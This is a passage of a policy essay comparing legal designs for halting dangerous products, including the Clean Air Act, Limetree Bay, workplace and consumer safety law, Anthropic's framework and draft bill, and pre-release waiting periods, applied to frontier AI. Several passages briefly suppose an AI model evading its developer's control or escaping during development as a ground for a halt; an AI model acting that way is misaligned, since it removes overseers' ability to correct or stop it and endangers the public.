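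Compensation depends on whether the risk existed when the business was closed. Suppose an inspector closes a café because of rats, and the owner gets rid of them before the hearing. The court may refuse to confirm the closure because no risk remains, but the owner gets no compensation because there were rats when the inspector closed the café. If there were never any rats, the council pays for the lost week. An owner who has removed the rats need not wait for the hearing before reopening. If the owner asks, the authority must decide within 14 days whether the risk has gone, and once it is satisfied, it has three days to issue a certificate that ends the notice.

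Compensation shifts the cost of a wrongful halt from the business to the public and gives officials a reason to check before they act. It would be much harder to apply to frontier AI, because a frontier model may bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a month, far more than a café loses when it closes for a week. An official facing a bill of that size might hesitate even when the danger was real. A legislature could cap the payment, but a low cap would leave the developer with most of the loss.

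### Hazardous cargo: a 30-day limit that officials can lift

The US law on transporting hazardous materials, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, has a weaker lapse provision. If the Secretary of Transportation determines that a violation or an unsafe practice is causing an imminent hazard, the Secretary can ban or restrict shipments, order a recall, or take vehicles and containers out of service, all without notice or a hearing. The order must be in writing, go no further than necessary to end the hazard, describe the problem, and explain how to get relief.

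The company has 20 days to petition for a formal hearing, which takes place inside the department. If the review is not complete 30 days after the petition, the order lapses unless the Secretary determines in writing that the hazard continues.

This rule protects companies less than it appears to. The time limit starts only when a company petitions, so an order that nobody challenges has no expiry date under this provision. The written determination also comes from the department that issued the order. Under the department's regulation, as set out in J. J. Keller's *Petitions for review of emergency orders*, the reviewer has 25 days to report. If nobody has decided the petition by day 30, the administrator who issued the order can extend it until someone does. As with renewals under the FRONTIER Act, the official must review the evidence again but does not have to convince anyone else.

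The date a review period starts can matter as much as its length. In a similar railroad safety law, reproduced by FindLaw, the 30 days run from the date of the order, so if a railroad petitions on day 20, the reviewers have ten days left. They would have the full 30 days if a chemical shipper petitioned on day 20, because the period for shippers starts with the petition.

| | Clean Air Act, section 303 | Food Safety Act, section 12 | Hazardous-materials law |
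|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when | EPA issues the order | The officer serves the notice | The company petitions for review |
| The halt lapses after | 60 days | 3 days | 30 days |
| What prevents the lapse | A lawsuit, for 14 days; then a court extension | An application to the court | A written finding by the Secretary |
| Must a judge act by a set day to keep the halt in force? | Yes, by day 74 | No | No |
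| Compensation for a mistaken halt | None in the section | Yes | None in the section |

Only the Clean Air Act fully matches the view that a halt should lapse unless a court confirms it.

### The Limetree Bay refinery

In 2021 EPA used section 303 to halt the entire Limetree Bay oil refinery on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. The refinery had stopped processing oil in 2012, and on February 1, 2021, an investor announced that production had resumed. Three days later the refinery's flare, a 230-foot tower that burns off excess gas, sprayed an oily mist over a neighbourhood where many residents depend on rainwater collected from their roofs. Of the first 135 household cisterns with test results, 70 were contaminated, according to EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021).

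The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its *Complaint* (2021) that in April the company sent gas to the flare with hydrogen sulfide concentrations that peaked at more than 565 times the permitted level. The smell made students and staff feel sick, and three schools stopped in-person teaching. In early May another release closed schools again, and the governor activated the National Guard. On May 12 fire engulfed the top of the flare for several hours, and oil again fell on homes, gardens and cisterns.

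The company stopped production that day and told EPA on May 13 that it would keep the refinery shut for an unspecified period. EPA still issued its order the next day. It explained in a single sentence why it had not sued first, stating that it was not practicable to wait for a lawsuit. Nothing obliged the company to stay shut, and it had not given up on reopening, which weakens the possible objection that EPA had time to ask a judge while the refinery was idle. VI Consortium quoted a company official who spoke of preparing for "a safe and environmentally-compliant restart".

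EPA also used the halt to gather evidence at the company's expense. The company had to hire EPA-approved auditors who had not worked for the company in the previous three years. The auditors had to send their reports to EPA and the company at the same time, and could not show the company a draft. The company then had to submit a plan to correct the problems they found. This is a sensible use of a fixed period, because the agency or a judge would need this information to decide what should happen next.

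| Day | Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | May 14 | EPA issues the order |
| 42 | June 25 | Deadline for the audits, which the company met |
| 56 | July 9 | Original deadline for the corrective plan |
| 59 | July 12 | The government sues |
| 60 | July 13 | The order would have lapsed without a lawsuit |
| 74 | July 27 | The automatic extension ends |

The schedule left EPA only four days to review the plan before the order expired. In the complaint, filed one day before the expiration, government lawyers told the court that four days might not be enough. They added that the order did not require the company to carry out the plan, and that the refinery could restart after July 13 without telling EPA.

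By then the company no longer planned to reopen soon. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Stipulation* (2021), an agreement filed with the lawsuit, the company promised to notify the government and the court, and to submit the corrective plan, at least 90 days before any restart. It also promised to remove any imminent danger before restarting and to have air monitors running at nine sites at least 30 days beforehand. The marine terminal next to the refinery, which stores and ships oil, could keep operating.

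On the same day, government lawyers asked the court to pause the case for 90 days, noting in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unopposed Motion to Stay All Deadlines* (2021) that the agreement "does not resolve" their claims. The agency had therefore gone to court because of the deadline, but both sides wanted to negotiate rather than have a judge examine the danger. The 90 days' notice was more useful to EPA than the 14-day extension because it gave EPA time to seek a new order if the company changed its mind.

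EPA was fortunate that the company was willing to sign. Limetree Bay was heading for a sale in bankruptcy, and its finances may have done as much as the order to keep the refinery closed. A profitable refinery eager to reopen would have had much less reason to sign, and EPA would then have needed an extension from a judge by July 27. In September, EPA's *Environmental information about the Limetree Bay Refinery* (2021) told potential buyers about the agreement and warned that they might need a new permit, with the best available pollution controls, before restarting. Two companies won the auction in December. Officials sent them a list of conditions for a restart in March 2022, almost ten months after the 60-day order, according to EPA's *Limetree Bay Terminals and Limetree Bay Refining, LLC*.

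EPA followed the same steps in 2021 against the New-Indy paper mill in South Carolina, which was emitting hydrogen sulfide. It issued an order, sued, received the automatic 14 days and asked the court for more time. The case settled with a $1.1 million penalty. Adashek lists only 16 uses of section 303 between 1971 and 2023, and some of them were lawsuits without an order. She describes no plant that reopened because a judge was too slow, but this is only mildly reassuring with so few cases.

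### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists a similar rule for AI as one option among several. It would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish test results for new models, report on their overall risks at least every six months, and have an independent evaluator review their work.

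A government agency would check the documents and could act on four kinds of violation: the company failed to complete or publish the required reports and evaluations; the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly; or the company's risk assessment or the evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

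Anthropic suggests several limits on this power, which lawmakers could combine. One, which it calls court enforcement, would require the agency to sue to obtain any remedy. For imminent catastrophic risks, lawmakers could either fast-track the lawsuits or permit provisional remedies, "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them". A fast-tracked lawsuit would leave the model in use until a judge acts, while a provisional remedy would take it out of use first and then require the agency to defend that decision.

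Another limit, "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. This would partly answer the worry that the government has too few engineers, because the company or an outside evaluator would make the technical judgment. But it would work poorly in emergencies. If someone discovered a dangerous capability a week after the latest risk report, the agency would have to wait for someone else to document it. At Limetree Bay, the auditors' findings arrived six weeks after the order. Lawmakers who wanted both limits could let the agency halt a model on its own finding but require an independent evaluator's support before a court extended the halt.

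Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an obvious interest in short halts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it nonetheless asked for a stronger power to block models than existing law or the bills then before Congress provided. The draft bill it circulated in October 2026 would give officials less discretion, because they would need a judge's approval before suspending a model.

### What the missing details would change

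The framework does not specify how long the "set period" should be, what the agency must prove, or whether filing a lawsuit is enough to keep the restrictions in force. Suppose an agency halts a hosted model on day 0 and sues on day 10, and the judge rules on day 80 without granting an extension. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | The halt ends on | Days of wrongful release, if the agency was right | Days of wrongful halt, if the developer was right |
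|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days; only a ruling prevents the lapse | Day 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 60 days; only a ruling prevents the lapse | Day 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 60 days, plus 14 for filing a lawsuit | Day 74 | 6 | 74 |
| 30 days; filing a lawsuit prevents the lapse | Day 80 | 0 | 80 |

The first and last rules both have a 30-day limit, but one allows a halt of 30 days and the other a halt of 80. When reading a bill of this kind, it therefore helps to check what stops the clock before looking at the number of days. Anthropic's wording suggests that only a court's decision would stop it. But a bill could treat a judge's short extension as upholding the remedy, which would make it similar to the Clean Air Act.

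The right time limit depends partly on how long it takes to check the danger. A magistrate can look at photographs of a filthy kitchen within days. Specialists may need weeks to find out whether a model gives real help towards making a biological weapon, so under a three-day limit the agency would have little more than a first impression to show the judge. A six-month limit would leave plenty of time for tests, but by then a newer model might have replaced the one in dispute, and a favourable ruling would help the developer very little.

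When the tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on the standard of proof. Suppose a judge hears the experts and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the model can do what the agency fears. The halt continues if the agency has to show only reasonable grounds for concern, but the model returns to the market if the agency has to show that it is probably right. A one-in-three chance seems ample reason to keep a model off the market when the feared result is thousands of deaths, but a weak reason when it is a modest financial loss, so a single fixed standard would handle one of these cases badly.

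Existing statutes offer limited guidance on what test a court should apply. British magistrates must be "satisfied" that the risk is imminent, while a US judge extending a Clean Air Act order has no statutory test to apply. A bill for AI could require reasonable grounds at the first extension and stronger grounds at each later one, since the agency will have had longer to run its tests.

### If the court is slow

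The main objection to this view is that a dangerous product can return even though nobody has found it safe. Even if the agency is right about the danger and sues on the first day, the order can lapse because the judge has a crowded calendar or the developer drags out the case. This is a realistic worry, since the government's 2023 pollution lawsuit against the chemical maker Denka ended two years later without a ruling on the danger.

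A court-ordered extension is the most direct remedy. The judge has to decide only whether the halt should continue for now, which is much easier than deciding whether the model is dangerous. The Clean Air Act allows such extensions, but the original order still expires if the judge does not respond in time. A bill could prevent this by keeping the halt in force until the judge rules on a timely request for an extension. It could also pause the time limit during any delay the developer requests.

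Extensions can become routine, though. Few judges would want to be responsible for releasing a model shortly before a disaster, and a judge who has not yet understood the evidence may grant another month. After several rounds, the developer would be no better off than under a rule that continues the suspension by default. Requiring new findings for each extension would help, provided that the judge reads them.

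Giving these cases priority over other lawsuits would bring them before a judge sooner. It wouldn't make the tests any faster, and an instruction to hurry has limited force if ignoring it has no consequence. A lapse gives the instruction more weight because the judge knows that doing nothing will put the product back on the market, whereas a halt that stands during review lets the judge put off a difficult decision without changing the product's status.

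Partial restrictions could also continue after the full halt ends. In 1994 EPA shut down the Minerec chemical plant in Arizona, then let it resume limited production with monitoring devices, according to Adashek. The Limetree Bay agreement similarly included a notice period and air monitors. The developer of a suspended AI model might restore access for ordinary customers but keep the disputed capability disabled, preserve its records, and give the agency two weeks' notice before lifting the remaining limits. A mistaken order would then cost the developer less, and the agency would have time to return to court if new evidence appeared.

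The statute would have to impose such restrictions itself or let a judge do so. Limetree Bay accepted its conditions voluntarily, but a developer that expects the order to lapse next week has little reason to negotiate. The restrictions also work only if the developer can separate the dangerous part of the model from the rest. A model with strong hacking skills may be safe enough to return if the developer blocks hacking requests. But blocking particular requests would do little about a model that evades its developer's control, so the agency would still need an extension of the full halt.

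Open weights are the hardest case for this view because their release cannot be reversed. The obvious partial restriction, a ban on publishing the weights until the court rules, amounts to a full halt for a developer whose product is the published weights. Supporters of a lapse therefore have to either make an exception for irreversible releases or accept that a missed deadline may settle the matter permanently.

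## The view that only a court should order a halt

A rule that ends suspensions by default limits how long officials can keep a product off the market on their own judgment, but they can still remove it immediately. Supporters of a court-only rule would take that power away. The agency would have to bring its evidence to a judge, and the company could keep selling the product until the judge ordered it to stop.

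Supporters of this view start with the incentives of the people deciding. The official who signs a halt works for the agency that made the accusation. If a heater she left on sale kills someone, the newspapers will blame her, but few people will notice if she stops the sale of a safe one. A judge has less at stake either way, and hearing both sides can bring out facts that the agency missed. The manufacturer's engineers might know, for instance, that all three owners had used the same brand of extension lead.

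Supporters also doubt that emergencies require officials to act alone. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two, before hearing from the company if necessary, so an agency with sworn statements from fire investigators would lose only days. If the agency cannot persuade a judge even provisionally, its case is probably weak, although it may simply lack information because the company holds most of the test results.

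Officials can have bad motives as well as bad evidence. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic's technology and the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. According to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*, she found that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic". By then, six agencies had ended contracts with the company or stopped using its products. Anthropic would have avoided those losses if the government had needed a judge's approval first. However, the measures concerned what the government buys, not whether a model was dangerous. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* also notes that an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions in a separate case.

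### Dangerous workplaces and consumer products

Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets only a court order a halt at most American workplaces. It covers dangers that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before the government's ordinary enforcement procedures could remove them. A mine inspector who finds such a danger orders the miners out, but a factory inspector can only tell the employer and the workers about it and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. When writing the Act, Congress considered letting officials stop the work themselves but decided against it.

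Once the Secretary files a petition, a federal district judge can order whatever steps are needed to remove the danger and can bar people from the area. The judge may do this without notifying the employer, but that order lasts at most five days, compared with 14 under the ordinary federal rules. If the Secretary wants the stoppage to continue, government lawyers have to defend it at a hearing within the week. An injunction can then last until the enforcement case ends. The order cannot keep out people needed to fix the danger or to keep a continuous process ready to restart. A halt on an AI model would need a similar exception, because engineers cannot test a repair without running the model.

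If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to go to court, the Act also lets a worker who may be injured as a result ask a judge to compel the Secretary to do so. This safeguard is valuable because nothing stops unless the agency sues. Workers also have some protection while they wait. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get official help. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered virus have no comparable way to avoid the danger.

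The heaters would fall under section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. It lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission sue the manufacturer, distributors and retailers of an "imminently hazardous" product, ask the court to seize the product, or do both. Such a product presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. The judge can grant temporary or permanent relief, including public warnings, a recall, repairs, replacements and refunds. The section sets no deadline for the judge, and the product can stay on sale until the judge issues an order.

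Much of the delay may come before a case reaches a judge. In December 1986 the commission voted to seek a section 12 lawsuit over all-terrain vehicles, which had been involved in hundreds of deaths. The Justice Department took a year to file it, a delay that a fast court would have done little to shorten. It filed the suit together with a settlement in which the distributors agreed to stop selling three-wheeled models.

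The power to get an order without notice would matter even more for AI than for factories. If the developer of an open model learned of a lawsuit before the hearing, it could publish the weights and make the hearing largely pointless. If the agency instead obtained a restraining order before telling the developer about the lawsuit, the weights would stay private until both sides could argue. A court-only rule can therefore protect against irreversible releases, but only if the agency learns of the danger early enough.

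### What the agency has to prove

The four-part test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which the government won as the defendant. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court required the groups to show that such harm was likely, and held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm they feared.

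For the heaters, a judge would ask whether the agency will probably prove that the thermostat is to blame, whether fires are likely before the trial ends, whether the danger to owners outweighs the manufacturer's lost winter sales, and what the public interest requires. When the government is a party, judges usually treat the last two questions as one. The first question is the difficult one for the agency, because a one-in-three chance that the thermostat is faulty might not be enough, however deadly the fires.

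Some federal courts soften this with a sliding scale that lets very serious harm make up for a weaker chance of winning. The federal appeals court in Washington long used such a scale but has repeatedly left open whether *Winter* still allows it. This uncertainty is important for AI because the main worry is about unlikely but enormous dangers, and several proposals would send every case to Washington.

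Courts have sometimes made the test easier when the government sues to enforce a safety law. In *United States v. Odessa Union Warehouse* (1987), a case about insanitary grain storage, a federal appeals court held that a judge can presume harm once the government shows it will probably prove a violation, because Congress had already decided that violations endanger the public. The Supreme Court may have weakened this approach in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), a labour case, when it told judges to apply the ordinary four-part test unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. The Court did not rule on safety laws, so some agencies may still be able to use the presumption.

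The presumption also requires a violation, and a frontier model could be dangerous even if no one has broken a rule. A legislature that wants judges to halt such models has to make the danger itself a ground for an order, as the workplace and consumer laws do, and should specify how likely the harm must be.

A company that wins its case may still get no compensation for the weeks its product was suspended. A private party that obtains an injunction normally has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses in case the judge was wrong to grant it, but the federal government is exempt.

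### Anthropic's October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the bill's last edit to September 29 and gives training and revenue thresholds that match those in the company's June framework.

Under the draft, the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These figures match the FRONTIER Act's, but the draft covers fewer causes. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so the government apparently could not block a model for helping someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon.

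Much of the early warning would come from independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

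Commerce would then have to petition the federal district court in Washington. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider the harm a halt would cause the developer, its users and the public. No other department, agency or officer could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

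Commerce could not impose an interim remedy itself. According to Rijo, a court's halt would last 45 days, so the draft would combine two designs, in which only a court could impose the halt and the halt would then expire. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, mentions a deadline for the judge. Commerce could presumably ask for a restraining order under the ordinary federal rules while it waited, but a developer would argue that Congress meant the draft's stricter test to apply to any suspension.

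| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| The model's status while the judge decides | Suspended, if the Secretary keeps renewing the order | In use, unless the judge grants temporary relief |
| Deference to Commerce | Considerable | None |
| Length of the halt | 45 days at most, then renewable periods of 90 days | 45 days |
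| Outside assessors | Licensed | Registered, and able to certify themselves |

Suppose an evaluator finishes an assessment on day 0 and tells the Commerce Department on day 3. The department's lawyers file on day 10, and a judge rules on day 24. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would go offline on day 24, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend it on day 3 if the risk was too imminent for advance notice. The three-week wait would protect the developer from a mistaken Secretary, but it would also give a thief, or a model that had escaped control, more time to act.

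The draft is narrower than the framework of options Anthropic published in June, because it seems to keep court enforcement but drop the provisional remedy for imminent risks. Anthropic's framework also gave agency rules a possible role in keeping guidance up to date, whereas Hashim reports that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Without such standards, each judge would have to decide how much risk is too much, while experts on both sides disagreed about how to measure the risk as well as how large it is.

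### What critics and supporters make of it

Anthropic drafted rules that would apply to itself, and the court requirement would protect it from orders like the one it received in June, when the US government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim, who writes for the AI publication Transformer, sees the draft as Anthropic protecting itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. This explains the draft's caution but does not show that the caution is wrong. Anthropic's competitors and customers also have an interest in stopping arbitrary orders.

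Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, makes the most specific criticism, which is that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm from halting a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. Supporters could answer that the judge would have to find a risk of mass casualties before considering the harm from a halt. But a judge who found a small but real probability of catastrophe might still refuse the order, because the statute lists only the harm from a halt. The ordinary four-part test would at least have the judge consider both harms.

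Calvin's other objections appear among the reactions collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. He says the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, which is hard to prove about an event that has not happened. He also thinks the draft would stop state courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk, and so could leave judges with less power than they have now. That would be odd for a proposal that relies on judges, and it could matter soon because eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards.

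Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, is more favourable, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the emergency power if they distrusted the executive branch, because a president hostile to a particular company could easily abuse it. He also prefers the draft's rules on evaluators' access to information. His main complaint is that nobody would license the evaluators, who would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If he is right, the 72-hour duty would do little, because evaluators that avoided looking for dangers would have none to report.

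Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has defended the court requirement by comparing it to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He says that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz quotes his statement in a second post on thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He replies that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model could be permanent, and he wants the government to "take it down first" and argue afterwards.

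Mowshowitz adds that workplace law already comes close to this, because it allows a restraining order before the employer has heard of the case. This weakens his contrast a little, since a court-only rule with quick, secret orders would meet part of his demand. It also weakens Cimino's comparison, because the draft resembles workplace law only if a judge can act on a first look at the evidence, and a requirement for a detailed case with no deference seems designed for a slower, fuller hearing.

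The draft may also offer only limited protection. Cimino says it does not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, an official who could not persuade a judge might still send a developer an export letter like the one in June and have the model offline that evening. The reported ban on suspensions by any other agency does not clearly prevent this, because the June letter came from Commerce itself. The FRONTIER Act tries to close this gap by letting developers sue over any other measure taken on the ground of catastrophic risk. Without a similar clause, less careful officials could avoid a court-only rule by using other powers.

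Cimino has promised to rewrite the clause on state law, which he called "not precise enough", and has offered to keep discussing the burden on Commerce. On November 5, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft.

### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating their own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce it the following week. No text was public four days later, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so what is known about the bill comes from anonymous aides and lobbyists.

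Press accounts of the bill leave open whether a court would have to approve a block before it takes effect. Stan, relaying Reuters, describes a power for the government to block the release of models it judges unsafe. A company would have to sue in federal court to challenge the block, and its model would presumably stay off the market in the meantime unless the bill provided otherwise. A later Reuters story, which appears in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), reports that negotiators were debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model. This could mean that a judge must approve the block beforehand or only that a court can review it afterwards.

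According to the same story, the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Both powers would help the government build a case under either kind of procedure. The audits would also answer one of the strongest objections to a court-only rule, that an agency cannot persuade a judge without evidence. Newsquawk has since relayed a report by Punchbowl, a congressional news outlet, that the senators were close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

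### The case against any new power

Some people who distrust official halts do not want Congress to create a new procedure for them. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Ya Libnan. Besides reluctance to regulate, one reason for this view is that every later administration would inherit the new power, and officials could use it as a threat without ever issuing an order or facing a judge.

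In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably could not force companies to submit models for testing. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the government collect information about industry by inspecting books and records, but they thought it a poor basis for making a developer hand over a model. They suggested that companies instead voluntarily give models with materially new capabilities to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before general release.

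If the testers found a serious cyber danger, they would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If its director decided that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could use an existing emergency fund to help governments and companies find weaknesses and protect their networks. The model would still be released, but its likely targets would be better prepared. This is an attractive response to hacking because a hospital that has repaired its software is protected against other attackers too. It also avoids wrongful halts entirely, and a company that does not fear a shutdown has less reason to hide bad results.

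The plan's obvious weakness is that companies may not take part, as Ball and Frazier acknowledge. They expect companies to agree because none wants headlines about a cyberattack by an untested model, and because cooperation may head off compulsory rules. Those reasons are strongest for well-known companies that already work with the government. The plan also relies on defences that people can put in place within weeks. Software updates can make a hacking tool less effective, but nobody can prepare a population for a new virus in three weeks. Testing shortly before release also comes too late for a model that escapes during development.

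Events have also complicated the claim that existing law is enough. Ball and Frazier did not consider export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic a month later. Declining to create a power to halt models therefore left officials to halt them under a law written for another purpose.

Liability is the other part of this view. Ball has written a draft statute that would impose transparency duties on the largest developers and preserve state laws of general application, including common law, consumer protection and criminal law. People harmed by a model could still sue, and the risk of paying damages would give the developer a reason to find faults that no regulator had thought of. Damages work less well for the largest dangers. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is about the same whether its model might cause harm equal to everything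 it owns or a hundred times that amount.

Under ordinary law, judges can issue injunctions as well as award damages. The states suing OpenAI want an injunction, so a judge may have to decide whether to stop work on a model even without a new federal power. But in the draft, Ball objects to state rules on how developers design, train and release models, and a state court's order against testing would be very close to such a rule.

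## The view that products should wait before release

Officials and judges usually halt a product after people have begun to use it, when wrongly halting it or wrongly leaving it on sale does the most harm. Supporters of a waiting period want the government to examine the product before release. If the heater manufacturer had to notify the agency in September and wait 30 days before shipping, the agency's engineers could test the thermostat while every heater was still in the warehouse. That delay would cost the manufacturer much less than a halt in December, after shops have advertised the heaters and customers have thrown away their old ones.

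The same is true of an AI model. Before release, no hospital has built its records system around the model, so nobody has to weigh its dangers against the dangers of switching it off. If the company disputes the agency's findings, a judge has time to hear the experts, because no customer is at risk in the meantime. For open weights, only review before publication can keep the model out of circulation.

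A waiting period also gets evidence to the agency sooner. In an emergency, officials have to get test results from a company that may be about to sue them. If the waiting period starts only when the company submits its results, the company has good reason to send a complete file.

The best-known success of this approach is the delay that kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide, off the American market. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Under the law at the time, the application would take effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly judged the evidence incomplete, and each new submission started another 60 days. The company was still waiting when reports of birth defects arrived from Germany in late 1961. Kelsey had kept the drug out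 of American pharmacies without having to prove it was dangerous, but a less persistent reviewer could have released it by missing a deadline. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before anyone could sell it.

The main drawback of a waiting period is that it delays safe products too. If an agency holds 100 products for 30 days each and finds that one is dangerous, the makers of the other 99 lose 2,970 days of sales between them. Lawmakers also still have to choose a default for when the reviewer has neither cleared nor refused a product by the deadline.

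### Three American clocks

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. If the agencies do nothing, the companies may merge. Congress wanted to avoid cases like El Paso Natural Gas's 1957 purchase of another pipeline company, which took the government 17 years to undo.

An agency that wants more time can demand more documents, which it does in about 2 per cent of notified mergers. The companies must then wait until both have substantially complied and, in most cases, for another 30 days. After that, they can merge unless the agency persuades a judge to block the merger. Companies often give the agency extra time by withdrawing and refiling their notice, or by promising not to merge before a certain date, because they would rather wait another month than face a huge demand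 for documents or a lawsuit.

Drug trials have a waiting period of the same length, but the regulator has more power when it ends. A company may start giving an experimental drug to volunteers 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold", which it can do without a judge. A hold reverses the default, so the trial cannot start until the FDA lifts it. The FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days of receiving a complete response to its objections, but if it is late, the trial still has to wait.

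A rule that releases products by default is easier to accept for a drug trial than for a frontier AI model. A drug's first trials usually involve a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk and are closely monitored by doctors, whereas a new AI model may have millions of users on its first day.

The third waiting period applies to new industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976. A company has to notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing. Until 2016, it could go ahead after 90 days unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Congress then changed the default, and EPA must now make a formal finding about the chemical's risk, and impose any restrictions that follow from it, before the company can start manufacturing.

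| | Mergers | Drug trials | New chemicals until 2016 | New chemicals since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First waiting period | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| If the agency is silent | The companies may merge | The trial may begin | Manufacturing may begin | The company keeps waiting |
| What the agency needs to stop it | A court order | Its own order | A finding of risk, and action on it | Nothing, until it makes a finding |

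### What happened after Congress changed the chemicals default

The 2016 reform allows a rare comparison of two defaults for the same kind of product under the same agency. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, before the reform the agency issued a risk determination for about 20 per cent of submissions. It "dropped" the other 80 per cent from further review, and the companies could sell those chemicals. EPA staff may have examined some of the dropped chemicals and seen no reason to continue. Since the reform, EPA has had to reach a finding on every notice, and it estimates that this requirement increased its workload about fivefold.

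The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the new reviews took. The table gives its figures for standard notices from *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), by the year EPA finished the review. Percentages are rounded.

| Year | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
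| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

GAO's figures begin on the day of the reform, so they do not include earlier review times. Under the old law, though, a company could usually start after 90 days whether or not EPA had finished, and most companies have waited at least twice as long since the reform.

The backlog has also lasted. EPA had 427 notices under review on April 1, 2025. On May 28, 2026, it had 453, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a page published by the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association. Of these, 416 were more than 90 days old and 307 had been waiting for over a year. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) gives a backlog of 571 on June 1, down from 584 in January, but this count probably includes applications for exemptions.

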